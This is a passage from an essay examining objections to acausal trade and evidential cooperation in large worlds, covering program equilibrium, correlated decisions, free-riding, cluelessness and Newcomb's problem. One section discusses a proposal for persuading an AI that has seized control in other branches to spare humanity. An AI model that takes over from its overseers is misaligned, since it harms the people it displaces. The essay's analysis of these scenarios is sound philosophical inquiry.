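Suppose a civilization that loves forests thinks that a distant civilization, which loves monuments, will plant forests in return for monuments. The monument lovers will never see whether anyone built the monuments. If they are going to plant forests regardless, the forest lovers do better by building nothing. Likewise, there is no point in cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock will cooperate whatever its opponent does.

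As in the twin example, a deal makes sense only if the monument lovers' prediction varies with what the forest lovers actually decide. A forecaster can be accurate in general without meeting this condition. Suppose she has learned that 90% of forest-loving civilizations build monuments, so she assigns a 90% probability to each of them. Her forecasts are well calibrated, and she is usually right. But she would assign 90% to a particular civilization whether or not it builds, so the correlation *p* − *q* is zero.

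Suppose the forecaster can simulate actual members of a class but responds only to the proportion who help. If the class has 1,000 members, one member's refusal changes that proportion by 0.001. This gives a correlation of 0.001, far below the 0.1 needed in the twin example. One member could still have reason to help if more than 100 such forecasters wanted the same thing from the class, because a single sacrifice would then bring a small return from each of them.

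She might object that the other 999 are likely to choose as she does, so her decision is evidence about the whole class. That would restore the correlation, but it relies on similarity between agents, which is the basis of ECL. She would have to be similar to the other members of her class, though not to the forecaster.

Armstrong uses the same point to explain why an unusual agent might decline to trade. He imagines a large population of humans who share the same values. One of them becomes dictator, and by coincidence she reasons quite differently from the rest. A distant modeler who doesn't know which human became dictator treats humanity according to what it predicts humans typically decide. The dictator's own decision barely affects that prediction, so she can keep everything for herself. A community can't exploit this by deliberately choosing an unusual dictator, because a modeler could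 then predict the choice. But Armstrong concludes that if every civilization is unusual enough, there may be no trade at all.

### Simulations within simulations

Predicting another agent's actual choice is circular when each agent's decision depends on a prediction of the other's. Civilization A's simulation of B has to include B's simulation of A, which has to include A's simulation of B, and so on. If each civilization can spend 1% of its computing power on simulating the other, the simulated B has at most 1% of A's power, and the A inside that simulation has at most 0.01%. After a few levels, too little power is left for a detailed simulation, and the innermost one has not produced a decision that the others can use.

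The forum essay *acausal normalcy* describes this as the usual story about acausal trade and rejects it, arguing that agents can reason about each other without simulating each other. The mathematics behind that argument comes from the study of program equilibrium, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and the program can read the other player's program before it acts.

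Tennenholtz's simplest solution is a program that helps if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise refuses. If both players in the twin example submit it, each gets 9. A player who submits anything else against it gets 0 at best, because it refuses to help. The program doesn't need to simulate the other one, since it only compares the two texts, which takes a moment. But the method is fragile, because two programs that behave identically will refuse to help each other if one contains an extra space.

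Barasz and colleagues avoided this problem in 2014 by having programs look for proofs. Their basic program helps if it can prove that the other program will help it. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that two such programs will help each other rather than wait for each other forever, even if their code differs. Barasz and colleagues also considered a more careful program that checks whether its opponent would refuse to help a program that never helps. This check lets it withhold help from opponents like the rock, which would help regardless.

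Payor's lemma, which *acausal normalcy* recommends as a simpler alternative, shows how such reasoning can end. Let *x* be the statement "both agents help", and let □*x* mean that there is a proof of *x*. Suppose each agent follows the rule of helping if there is a proof that □*x* implies *x*, in other words, a proof that a proof of mutual help would be enough to bring it about. Then:

1. If *x* is true, "□*x* implies *x*" is true as well, as a matter of plain logic.
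2. Anyone with a proof of *x* can therefore turn it into a proof of "□*x* implies *x*".
3. By the agents' rule, a proof of "□*x* implies *x*" leads both to help. So if there is a proof of *x*, then *x* is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 are themselves a proof of "□*x* implies *x*", which is what the rule asks for.
5. Both agents help.

Real agents can't search through infinitely many proofs. Andrew Critch showed that a version of the Löb result still holds for programs that only examine proofs up to a fixed length, as long as the limit is high enough.

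Simulation can also work if it has a way to stop. In 2019 Oesterheld proposed a program that helps with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its decision. When two of these programs meet, each simulation has a chance ε of ending the chain by helping, and every earlier step then copies that decision. If ε is 0.05, the chain averages about 20 nested calls and runs past 100 less than 1% of the time.

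The random help does little harm in the twin example. A player who never helps gets help from this program only 5% of the time, so she expects 0.5, whereas a player who always helps expects 9. The program creates a correlation of 0.95 between its choice and hers. A larger ε would shorten the chain. At ε = 0.5, the chain averages two calls, and never helping is worth 5, still less than 9. But the program then wastes help on half of the opponents who would never return it.

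These results disprove the claim that mutual prediction always leads to an endless regress. But they assume access to the other agent's source code, which nobody has for a distant civilization. Payor's lemma also starts from the premise that both agents follow the rule, and a civilization would have to establish that about a stranger by some other means. If A thinks that only a share *s* of the agents matching its description of B follow the rule, then A's helping can raise the chance that B helps by at most *s*. In the twin example, *s* would have to exceed 0.1, and a proof about programs can't establish whether it does.

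Defenders answer that a trader can know much less about the other agent than its source code. The newer version of the wiki entry *Acausal Trade* suggests that it is enough to know, with some probability, that the other agent is a powerful optimizer with a certain utility function and can make use of resources. If one agent could do best by refusing to help, so could the other, and both would end up worse off. This argument works only if the two agents reason alike. A powerful optimizer that follows causal decision theory would agree that mutual help is better for both but still refuse to help.

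*Acausal normalcy* proposes that civilizations follow the norms that a great many civilizations would endorse on reflection, rather than search for individual partners. Its main candidate is respect for boundaries, such as getting someone's consent before entering their home or, on a cosmic scale, before filling their region of space with copies of oneself. Reasoning about a general norm takes much less computation than simulating a civilization, and a single act can satisfy many parties. But the essay doesn't argue at length that other civilizations would converge on this norm. It also says that such norms are probably not strong enough for AI systems to discover and obey them automatically.

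One reader of the essay replied that proofs can't entirely replace simulation, which was supposed to connect agents whose decisions would otherwise be unrelated. An agent who relies on proofs can deal only with agents she can prove will help if she does, and there may be few of them. The reader also conceded that nobody could simulate an agent they can't prove anything about.

### Sampling and free-riding

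Even a civilization that could simulate others accurately couldn't simulate them all. It might study a sample and decide how to trade based on that sample. But then each civilization has an incentive to free-ride, taking benefits from those that have never studied it and giving nothing in return. If enough civilizations do so, trade may collapse.

A defender can point out that the number of simulators grows with the number of civilizations. If each civilization simulates a million others, then each is simulated by a million others on average, however many there are. If they choose whom to simulate at random, almost every civilization will be simulated by some others. A civilization could reward only those it has simulated and seen rewarding the ones they simulate. If the others followed this policy, a civilization that refused to give rewards would lose those of about a million observers.

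Sampling supports cooperation only if traders can reward individual civilizations. Suppose each civilization instead uses its sample to estimate how generous civilizations are, and matches its own generosity to that estimate. One that refuses to contribute lowers the estimates of its million observers by about a millionth each. Together they give slightly less, but that loss is spread across the whole population. The civilization that caused it bears very little of the loss and keeps everything it would have contributed, so sampling undermines cooperation when traders know only averages.

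Rewarding individuals brings back some of the regress. To see whether a simulated civilization treats *its* million simulated civilizations well, the simulator has to run at least some of those too. One proposed shortcut is for the simulator to include a simulation of its own universe among those million. The simulated civilization then decides how to treat its simulator without knowing that it is doing so, and one further level of simulation is enough to test it. This gives the civilization a reason to be generous only if it cannot tell whether it is in the original universe or in a simulation.

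The average of a million is also a poor guide to any particular civilization, because simulators needn't sample at random. They would probably favor civilizations that are common, easy to deduce or rich in something they want. They might all ignore a strange civilization, which would then have no reason to cooperate. As long as the others can recognize its type, they can exclude it from their trades without losing much. The danger to trade comes from free-riders that a simulation using little compute can't distinguish from cooperators.

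### Partners with a shared past

All these difficulties are smaller for agents with a common history. Historians in one many-worlds branch would know a lot about another branch that split off recently. People in such branches mostly share the same values, but events can still go very differently.

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* describes one such case. In some branches humanity builds AI that does what its makers intend, and in others an AI with different goals takes over. Some human values have diminishing returns, so a society with billions of planets wouldn't much miss a few. Humans in a successful branch could simulate the AI from a failed one and use some of their planets for its goals if it spares the Earth. The AI can't be certain that it isn't in the simulation, and it gives up very little by sparing one planet.

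Even this proposal faces the search problem. Critics doubt that the successful humans could concentrate their payments on the AI that took over in a given branch. If too many AIs are possible, the humans can simulate only a few of them, and each AI should consider it unlikely that it is one of those. The AI also has to guess who might be simulating it. Sparing the humans wouldn't satisfy simulators who were, for example, crystalline beings that object to anyone breaking rocks. The proposal's defenders must argue that the simulators are more likely to be humans than such beings, which is plausible for an AI that humans built but isn't guaranteed.

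Another scenario removes most of the guesswork about distant agents. Several factions on Earth fail to agree on what to do with space, so they divide it and send out probes, each carrying an agent loyal to one faction's values. The probes travel so far apart that the expansion of space cuts them off from one another. On arrival, each agent turns much of the local matter and energy into computers, first to work out how to pursue its own goals and later to simulate the other agents. It can also use old light to learn about regions it will never reach. If two agents discover that each would have preferred the other's region, each can use its own region to serve the other's values, provided its simulations make it confident enough that the other is doing the same.

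Here a trader knows that the others exist, what they want and roughly how they were built. If the factions exchanged designs before launch, she could even have their source code, and the results about programs would apply almost directly. The difficulty of modeling would then not be enough reason to reject trade. The scenario's proponent concedes that it is set up to favor trade, and that limits on simulation may rule out trade between universes. The scenario shows that reciprocal modeling could be feasible for agents with a common origin, but they would be a tiny minority of the agents in a large world. These agents might also have done as well without modeling each other, if the factions had agreed before launch on what to do when a probe found a region better suited to another faction.

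### Whether civilizations fall into a few types

Most of these difficulties in modeling strangers depend on how varied advanced civilizations are. If they fall into a manageable number of types, a modeler can study the common ones, and others can study her type in return. If nearly every civilization is unique, the double decrease reduces the gains from trade to almost nothing, and no realistic amount of computing power would be enough to search for partners.

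There are some reasons to expect distant agents to resemble one another. An agent can pursue nearly any goal more easily if it survives, keeps its values and acquires resources, so powerful agents may share those aims. Evolution may often produce creatures that learn from reward and punishment. *Acausal Trade* adds that agents with different assumptions about the universe are more likely to agree that simple goals exist somewhere than that complicated ones do. But a trader can't use shared aims such as survival to work out what to offer. An agent that wants resources in its own region gains nothing from resources in another universe unless it cares what someone does with them there.

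Acausal trade requires agents' methods of reasoning about deals to cluster, as well as their values. Two civilizations that both want more art elsewhere can still fail to trade if they use different decision theories, or if each finds the other's idea of a fair division unacceptable. Trade is most feasible when there are a moderate number of value systems and agents reason about deals in much the same way.

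A future civilization could investigate this by simulating many histories of evolving life, or by surveying the technological species within its reach and extrapolating. Some defenders expect a civilization's values to stop changing once it has mastered advanced technology. If so, a modeler could simulate its early history and skip the enormous computations that come later. If even a superintelligent AI found the full range of universes too hard to survey, it could consider only those with physics like its own, and others with the same limits might do so too. Humans can't yet do any of this, and they have been able to study only one technological civilization, their own.

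## The objection that decisions are not correlated across different values

Some skeptics accept non-causal decision theory and accept that the world is large, but think ECL should change almost nothing about what people do. They doubt that a person's choice is much evidence about what agents with different values choose, or that she could ever learn what those agents want. This objection applies to ECL but not to reciprocal modeling.

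Jim Buhler sets out this position in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, which he wrote in June 2023 and posted later. "Cause prio" is short for cause prioritization, the choice of which of the world's problems to work on. Buhler fully accepts that people should engage in ECL in theory, but argues that in practice they should act as they would have anyway. He warns that he stated his views more strongly than he held them and may no longer hold all of them.

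### What would have to be true for ECL to matter

Buhler imagines Alice, who plans a career reducing s-risks and then learns about ECL. He calls the agents whose choices are correlated with hers her "analogs". ECL asks her to serve a compromise between her values and theirs, but this changes what she does only if three conditions hold:

1. A non-trivial number of her analogs have values different from hers.
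2. She can find out what those values are and how common each is, at least well enough to adopt some useful rules of thumb.
3. She knows of actions that serve the compromise better than her work on s-risks would.

Buhler focuses on the second condition and doesn't claim to have examined the other two closely. He thinks Alice should assume by default that she can't meet it, and keep working on s-risks unless someone gives her a good argument otherwise. There are far more ways to promote something irrelevant than to promote what her analogs value, so if she tries, she will probably make a sacrifice and get nothing for it.

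The twin example gives a rough idea of how much she would need to know. Suppose helping still lowers the helper's payoff by 1, but is worth 10 to the partner only if the helper guesses correctly what the partner wants. Let the correlation between their choices be 0.5, and let *h* be the probability that a guess is right. Each can expect 10 × 0.5 × *h* in return for helping, which exceeds the loss of 1 only if *h* is above 0.2. If a wrong guess does as much harm as a right one does good, *h* has to be above 0.6.

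### Why sharing a decision theory is not enough

Oesterheld often writes as if anyone who accepts superrationality were correlated with everyone else who does. Buhler thinks this is the main mistake in the case for ECL. In his view, correlation also requires two agents to process information so similarly that the same evidence would lead them to the same beliefs about whether their choices are correlated. They also need to have seen compatible evidence.

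People rarely meet that standard, even with themselves. Alice might respond differently to the same argument depending on her mood or on who explained it to her. Buhler says that on an ambitious day, he would respond to a prisoner's dilemma by listing the conditions for correlation, estimating whether the other player meets them, and calculating what to do. On another day, he would assume that the two of them aren't correlated, decide that checking wasn't worth his time, and refuse to cooperate.

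In an online argument, one person said they would cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with anyone else who accepted superrationality. The other replied that they were completely convinced of superrationality but would defect anyway, because they didn't believe the two of them were correlated. If both were sincere, accepting the theory wasn't enough to make them choose alike. Nguyen and Aldred similarly suggest that there may be several clusters of decision-making processes, with agents correlated only within their own cluster.

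Buhler next asks where correlations come from. Suppose that Alice, after lunch, plays a prisoner's dilemma against herself as she was before lunch, and another against a random believer in superrationality from somewhere in the multiverse. Her earlier self is surely more likely to be correlated with her. He compares this to two animals that look and behave alike, usually because they have a common ancestor and only rarely because they evolved the same features separately. His argument is:

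1. If two agents' choices are correlated, the most likely reason is a shared origin, such as similar genes, experiences or mental architecture.
2. A shared origin also has a large influence on what agents value.
3. The values of Alice's analogs are therefore unlikely to be typical of agents who accept superrationality.

On this view, her analogs either roughly share her values, which leaves little to trade, or have values that she can hardly predict.

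The lunch example makes it plausible that an agent who shares Alice's origin is likely to be correlated with her. The first premise is the converse, that an agent who is correlated with her is likely to share her origin. The example doesn't establish this, because it also depends on how many agents of each kind there are. Suppose a near-copy of Alice has a 90% chance of being correlated with her, and a stranger has a one-in-a-million chance. Strangers would still make up most of the agents correlated with her if they outnumbered near-copies by more than 900,000 to one, which could easily be the case in a large world.

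A shared origin also doesn't guarantee shared values. Siblings can reason alike and still disagree about politics or the treatment of animals. If most of Alice's analogs do have a background like hers, the people around her who think as she does but care about other things are a sample of what her analogs might want, so she would have some reason to give weight to those people's values. This would be a much more modest compromise than one with the whole multiverse, but it would still change what she does.

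### Could Alice find out what her analogs want?

Buhler considers and rejects three arguments that an agent could estimate her analogs' values. The first is that these values are roughly representative of everyone who accepts superrationality, and that she has some clues about what such agents tend to value. Buhler agrees that she has some clues, but he rejects the claim that her analogs are representative, for the reasons just given about origins.

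The second argument is only that the analogs who do not share Alice's values are representative. It also depends on her being able to estimate how numerous they are. But these agents, too, have to reason like Alice, and Buhler thinks there are only a few specific ways to end up reasoning like her. It would be a surprising coincidence if agents were equally likely to do so whatever their values. He admits that he is relying on intuition, but thinks the burden of proof falls on those who say the sample is representative. He also knows of no method for estimating the proportion of these agents.

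Third, Alice could work out the paths by which an agent might come to be correlated with her, and predict the values each would produce. Buhler considers this the least plausible of the three possibilities. She would need simulations accurate enough to follow the consequences of tiny differences, and the results would apply only to her own analogs. He expects the simulations to use more resources than she could gain, and thinks a version that used few resources would leave her worse off than ignoring ECL.

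Nguyen and Aldred think people can manage with much less information. They recommend actions that would probably benefit a broad range of agents without taking much away from one's own goals, such as being more open to other moral views. In the calculation above, the broad benefit raises *h*, and the small sacrifice is easier to outweigh. Buhler doubts that Alice will find any such easy opportunities, but his argument about origins doesn't rule them out. An action that most value systems would welcome is a reasonable bet even if she doesn't know which of those systems her analogs have.

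In conversation with Nguyen and Aldred, Oesterheld estimated that acting on ECL is worth about as much to him as multiplying his resources, and those of the agents who share his values and are strongly correlated with him, by 1.5 to 5. If Buhler is right, the multiplier is close to 1.

### How much correlation a deal requires

Buhler says that DiGiovanni makes the same case better. DiGiovanni doubts that ECL should guide the actions of humans and early AI systems, and thinks it probably shouldn't guide those of advanced superintelligences either. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents' decisions would plausibly be much more correlated with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't. In a later note, he writes that his argument basically holds up, though he considers other topics more important.

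How damaging this is depends on what "much more" means. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* works out how strong the correlations have to be for a deal to benefit both sides. In its first example, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send Alice any amount he likes. Each thinks that joining the deal makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to join. Alice expects to gain if Bob's payment is above $2, and Bob expects to gain if it is below $2.50. Finnveden suggests $2.33, at which each expects to gain about $0.17.

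Let *c*(A, B) be the correlation that Alice believes she has with Bob, and *c*(B, A) the correlation that Bob believes he has with Alice. Let *m*(A) be how much Alice can do for Bob per unit she gives up, and *m*(B) how much Bob can do for Alice. If either of them can freely adjust how much to contribute, there is a deal that both prefer to no deal whenever

*c*(A, B) × *c*(B, A) × *m*(A) × *m*(B) > 1.

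In the example, this comes to 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 = 1.25.

In a large world, an agent also has to consider her correlation with others who share her values. Finnveden imagines one population that wants paperclips and another that wants staples. Each paperclip lover could make six staples with the resources she needs for one paperclip. The staple lovers can make either item equally cheaply. Every agent has a correlation of 0.1 with members of the other population and 0.2 with members of her own. Two such agents on their own couldn't make a deal, because 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 is only 0.06. In large populations the condition becomes

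[*c*(A, B) / *c*(A, A)] × [*c*(B, A) / *c*(B, B)] × *m*(A) × *m*(B) > 1,

where *c*(A, A) and *c*(B, B) are the correlations within each population. The left side is now 0.5 × 0.5 × 6 = 1.5, so a deal is possible. If the populations are equally large, one that works is for each paperclip lover to give up one paperclip and make six staples, while each staple lover gives up between two and three staples and makes that many paperclips.

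The deal becomes possible because joining now requires a smaller sacrifice. When a paperclip lover joins, her values lose out mainly because others like her become more likely to join too. With a correlation of 0.2, that loss is only a fifth of what it would be if they were all certain to copy her.

Buhler's claim that correlations are fragile does little to show that this condition fails. If correlations are fragile, they are lower between agents with the same values as well as between agents with different values. If Alice's mood is enough to break her correlation with a random alien, it may also break her correlation with most of the people who share her concern about s-risks. Dividing all four correlations by 1,000 does not change whether the condition holds. Buhler's claim about shared origins is a much stronger objection, because it implies that *c*(A, B) is small *compared with* *c*(A,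 A).

If agents in each population are correlated 100 times as strongly with one another as with agents in the other population, the condition requires *m*(A) × *m*(B) to be above 10,000. Agents on each side would have to do more than 100 units of good for the other side per unit given up, or one side would have to do even more to make up for the other doing less. Such opportunities may exist. Oesterheld's example, in which a person gives up 1 unit of relief from suffering to create 100 units of value for others, is on the borderline. But ordinary compromises, in which each side does two or three times as much good for the other as it gives up, would no longer be worthwhile.

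The same reasoning limits what Alice can gain from many strangers. Each of them has near-copies too, and is far more strongly correlated with those than with her. With the figures used earlier (a correlation of 0.9 with near-copies and one in a million with strangers), each unit given up would have to produce more than 900,000 units in total for others. That isn't realistic if she can help only one value system at a time, but it might be if a single action benefits a million of them. If DiGiovanni is right, the best remaining case for ECL probably involves goods that a great many value systems share. Forethought, which emphasizes such goods, still recommends encouraging ECL.

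The condition doesn't depend on how many agents are on each side. If paperclip lovers are 100 times as numerous as staple lovers, each paperclip lover can contribute a hundredth as much and the deal still works, though it then makes little difference to any one of them. Buhler concedes that the gains might be large even if very few analogs have different values, as long as there are enormously many analogs overall. But a larger world also multiplies everything else that Alice's analogs do for her values, so the deal remains a small part of what her choice achieves.

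Finnveden expects agents to be more strongly correlated with those who resemble them, and doubts that the correlation part of the condition could reasonably exceed 1. He and DiGiovanni therefore agree about the direction of the effect and may differ only about its size, which nobody has measured. Finnveden's calculation also assumes that all members of a population are in the same situation, and that everyone knows everyone's beliefs and the size of each population. He hopes that some variation and uncertainty wouldn't ruin cooperation, but acknowledges that they would make fair deals harder to find.

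### Correlations that nobody can check

The correlations in Finnveden's condition are beliefs, and two well-informed agents might never agree on them. Suppose Alice and Bob are computer programs. Each can read the other's code but can't work out what it will do, because the two are equally complex. Alice notices that their code has a similar structure and concludes that they will probably either both help or both refuse. To use this conclusion, she needs beliefs about what Bob's program does if hers helps and what it does if hers refuses. But her code already determines her decision, although she doesn't yet know what it is, so one of these cases is mathematically impossible.

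Alice may eventually learn what Bob's program does, but she can't check what it would have done if her own program had produced a different result. She and Bob could therefore agree on every mathematical fact that either can test and still disagree about how their choices are correlated.

Now suppose Alice is considering a commitment that she hopes will lead to cooperation. Rules of thumb she has learned from experience with other programs suggest that Bob would react badly, so she decides against it. Bob has meanwhile concluded that he would have reciprocated. They fail to cooperate, and neither gets any evidence of a mistake, so this could happen repeatedly. Logical inductors are idealized reasoners that gradually learn which mathematical claims to trust. With the wrong starting assumptions, even they can fail to cooperate with each other forever while their beliefs about actual mathematics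 become arbitrarily accurate.

Conversation might not solve this. Alice could announce that she will cooperate if Bob says "coconut", but Bob would still have to judge what her program would do if he said it. Both could occasionally cooperate at random, which might show them that the other reciprocates, but could also disrupt cooperation that was already working. Agents in separate universes can't use either method, because they can't talk and never see how the other responded.

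How often capable agents would disagree in this way is an open question. Learning might push them toward the same rules of thumb, because good rules for predicting real mathematics may also be good for judging correlations. Some disagreements would also be harmless. If the staple lovers think all correlations are 100 times weaker than the paperclip lovers do, both of their figures fall by the same factor and the deal still works. But if they think so only about their correlation with the paperclip lovers, the left side of the condition falls from 1.5 to 0.015.

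### A commitment that ignores local circumstances

Agents in a large world have very different options, so it isn't obvious which of their choices correspond. They may even have different ideas of what it means to do nothing. If a distant agent does someone a favor at no loss to itself, the beneficiary might regard the favor as normal behavior, while the distant agent regards it as cooperation that deserves something in return. Nguyen and Aldred mention unpublished work arguing that such differences make ECL irrelevant.

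They reply that agents can make the same choice at a more abstract level, by each committing to do its best, from now on, for the combined values of the agents it does ECL with. They are optimistic that this commitment would occur to many kinds of agents, that these agents could make it, and that their positions would be similar enough when they decide whether to make it. One agent's commitment would then be evidence that others commit too, even if their local options are very different. Differences in circumstances would reduce the value of ECL but not eliminate it.

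In Finnveden's more exact version, an agent looks for a joint policy, a set of instructions for everyone, that each party would expect to benefit her more than pursuing only her own values would. If several policies qualify, the agent prefers one that wastes nothing, divides the gains fairly and is easy for others to find. Because the argument for following this procedure doesn't depend on anyone's particular situation, Finnveden thinks it plausible that a decision to follow it is strong evidence that others will too.

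This answers the problem of different options well, and it partly answers Buhler's argument about shared origins. Unrelated species evolve similar features when a problem has few good solutions, as octopuses and vertebrates did with their eyes. If choosing the abstract commitment is like doing arithmetic, agents with nothing else in common could arrive at it. But Buhler's account of his good and bad days suggests that the choice isn't much like arithmetic yet, at least for humans, who can agree on the theory and still disagree about whether it is worth applying.

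Even with the commitment, Alice can't benefit her analogs until she has some idea of what they want. One way around this is to leave the question to more capable successors. Nguyen and Aldred argue that trying to ensure that future AI systems engage in ECL is itself a cooperative act, because humanity would join the civilizations that make the attempt, all of which benefit from those that succeed. People could do this without knowing what any alien values. The attempt has to be sincere, because a half-hearted one would be evidence that other civilizations are half-hearted too. Nguyen and Aldred also warn that this work might make AI systems less likely to have the values their makers intend.

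In a comment on their list, DiGiovanni questions whether people can make the commitment. Someone who sincerely intends to help other values doesn't force her future self to do so. Suppose she later has to decide whether to take an action that is much better for a broad range of values than for her own. Taking it may give her evidence only about agents in the same concrete situation, not about everyone who once considered the abstract commitment. She could make herself more likely to follow through by, for example, joining communities with different values. But the more specific her plan, the fewer agents elsewhere face the same decision. DiGiovanni is also wary of irreversibly changing his values on the basis of a philosophical argument he might later reject.

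He notes that an idealized agent could avoid that danger by changing its values in a way that reverts if the argument proves mistaken. An AI system that could reliably commit its future self might do something similar, so this objection applies more strongly to humans than to such a system.

Even agents who can commit themselves have to choose the same commitment. Finnveden gives an example with three agents, *i*, *j* and *k*, each of whom can press a button:

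- If *i* presses, *i* and *k* each lose $1 and *j* gains $3.
- If *j* presses, *j* and *k* each lose $1 and *i* gains $3.
- If *k* presses, *k* loses $1 and *i* and *j* each gain $1.

They can also transfer money to one another. If only *i* and *j* press, they gain $2 each and *k* loses $2. If all three press, their combined gain is $3, which is too little to give *i* and *j* $2 each without leaving *k* worse off than at the start. Finnveden's procedure recommends a deal that benefits all three, but *i* and *j* do better with a commitment that excludes *k*. Deciding to cooperate therefore doesn't settle whom to cooperate with, and *k* has little reason to expect a place in the deal.

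### When influence runs in a circle

Correlations can also be asymmetric. Nguyen and Aldred consider a case in which Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's is evidence about Charlie's, and Charlie's is evidence about Alice's, but not the other way around. They tentatively conclude that Alice should help Charlie, even though she influences Bob's behavior rather than Charlie's.

Alice, Bob and Charlie might all follow either of two rules. Under the first, each helps the person whose choice their own is evidence about, so Alice helps Bob, Bob helps Charlie, and Charlie helps Alice. Alice's compliance makes Bob's more likely, but she gains nothing from it because Bob helps Charlie. Under the second, each helps the person whose choice is evidence about their own, so Alice helps Charlie, Charlie helps Bob, and Bob helps Alice. Alice's compliance now makes it more likely that Bob helps her,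 and Bob and Charlie have the same kind of reason to comply.

If the three shared all their beliefs, influence couldn't run in only one direction. Whenever Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's is also evidence about Alice's, though one may be much stronger evidence than the other. A one-way link requires them to have different information. For example, a superintelligence might already know everything that humans do, so its choice would give it no new evidence about theirs, while a human's choice could still be evidence about the superintelligence.

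Circles like this one show that ECL doesn't require partners to influence each other directly. But they make Buhler's second condition harder to meet, because Alice has to know the values of the agents whose choices are evidence about hers, and those may not be the agents she influences. Nguyen and Aldred recommend leaving such details to the future.

### Cluelessness

Someone's choice might also be evidence about distant events that she has never thought of. A person is clueless about an action if she can't tell whether its consequences, including those she can't foresee, would be good or bad overall. Nguyen and Aldred discuss two versions of this worry.

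One objection is that a large world contains many things humans don't understand, and a decision to cooperate might be linked to some of them in ways that outweigh its intended benefits. Nguyen and Aldred agree that this could happen, but if such links exist, they exist for every choice. Someone who ignores ECL and works on farm animal welfare also gets evidence about what distant agents do, and she can't foresee all the implications of that either. Ignoring the links would avoid the problem only if they canceled out for people who don't think about them, which Nguyen and Aldred consider an odd assumption.

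The second version is a wager. If the world is large and acausal influence is real, a person may be clueless about what to do. If not, she can rely on the foreseeable effects of her actions. She might therefore decide to act as if the world were small and her influence only causal. Nguyen and Aldred are uncomfortable with this, because always assuming that one isn't clueless would lead to many other wagers that are hard to accept.

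A commenter gives a numerical example of why the wager is hard to justify by expected value. Suppose there is a 90% chance that acausal influence doesn't exist, in which case an action is worth 10^20. There is a 10% chance that it does exist, in which case we can only say that the action's expected value is between −5 × 10^50 and 10^51. The overall expected value is then between about −5 × 10^49 and 10^50, and the causal benefit of 10^20 is far too small to affect either figure. For the whole range to be positive, the chance of acausal influence would have to be below about 2 × 10^−31.

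This assumes that she can measure value on the same scale whether or not acausal influence counts. It also assumes that her evidence leaves the range that wide and that the range includes both positive and negative values. Not knowing most of an action's consequences doesn't establish this, because the evidence she does have might still favor one action over another. Skeptics have to argue separately that it doesn't. The commenter points out that if she were willing to use a single best estimate, it would be suspicious for that estimate to be near zero, since even slight evidence in either direction is multiplied across a vast number of agents.

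If the range is that wide, it undermines Buhler's advice as well as ECL. Alice's decision to keep working on s-risks is also evidence about what her analogs do, so it isn't a safe default. Buhler can defend her decision by arguing that most of her analogs share her values, which would make her choice evidence that they are working toward the same goals. But if their values are unpredictable, she is clueless about both options. Looking back at his 2023 draft, Buhler finds it amusing that he already worried about cluelessness in the case of ECL while still keen on other speculative projects that rested on seemingly arbitrary guesses.

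## The objection that acausal dealings rest on contested decision theories

A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) wouldn't help even an exact twin, because her choice doesn't affect the twin's. So if CDT is correct, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) fails no matter how strongly agents' choices are correlated.

Philosophers have argued about which decision theory is correct for more than fifty years, mostly through Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A player can take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the opaque one ("one-boxing"). A highly reliable predictor has already predicted her choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected her to one-box.

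### The case for causal decision theory

Causalists point out that the million is either already in the box or not. Two-boxing brings $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if it is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it isn't. Two-boxing therefore "dominates" one-boxing, meaning it does better in every possible case.

In 1979 David Lewis argued that a prisoner's dilemma between similar people has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action*, a philosophy paper, restates his version with Newcomb's payoffs. Each prisoner gets $1,000 if she informs on the other, and $1,000,000 if the other doesn't inform on her. The other prisoner's choice replaces the prediction. Anyone who two-boxes in Newcomb's problem because of dominance should therefore also inform on a similar prisoner.

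Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, give formulas that show where the theories differ. In a simplified form, let *K* be a fact that the agent's act can't influence, such as the contents of the box, and let *V*(*A*, *K*) be the expected value of doing *A* if *K* holds. The two theories evaluate an act as follows:

EDT: Σ Pr(*K* | *A*) × *V*(*A*, *K*)

CDT: Σ Pr(*K*) × *V*(*A*, *K*)

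In evaluating an act *A*, a follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of *K* given that she does *A*, while a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) uses the same probability of *K* for every act. If *K* is a distant agent's decision to help, the correlation *p* − *q* affects the EDT sum but not the CDT sum.

Lewis argued in 1981 that evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends an irrational policy of managing the news, and that it "commends the ostrich as rational". On this view, someone who follows evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) gives up resources to get good news about strangers whose behavior she doesn't affect.

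The smoking lesion is a standard counterexample to evidential decision theory (EDT). In it, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer. Susan values the pleasure of smoking at 1 and getting cancer at −100. If smokers get cancer 70 percentage points more often than non-smokers, EDT seems to imply that she should give up a pleasure worth 1 to avoid an expected loss of 70. But abstaining won't change whether she has the lesion, and most people think she should smoke.

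Philosophers lean toward two-boxing but are far from agreement. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a forum post from 2026, cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, in which two-boxing was the most common answer, at about 39%. In another PhilPapers survey, about 31% favored two-boxing and 21% one-boxing, while 47% gave some other answer. Larger surveys of the general public show a slight lead for one-boxing. These figures make it hard to justify near-certainty in the decision theory behind either choice, though they don't settle who is right.

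### The case against it

In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers average $11,000. Evidentialists therefore ask causalists, "Why ain'cha rich?" Lewis replied that two-boxers had worse opportunities. They nearly always face an empty opaque box, and the most anyone could get then is $1,000.

The reply is less convincing in the twin case. A causalist who faces her twin also has a poor opportunity, since the twin won't help, but the twin refuses because of the same reasoning that the causalist considers rational. The theories also disagree when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. With Newcomb's payoffs, one-boxing has the higher average return whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

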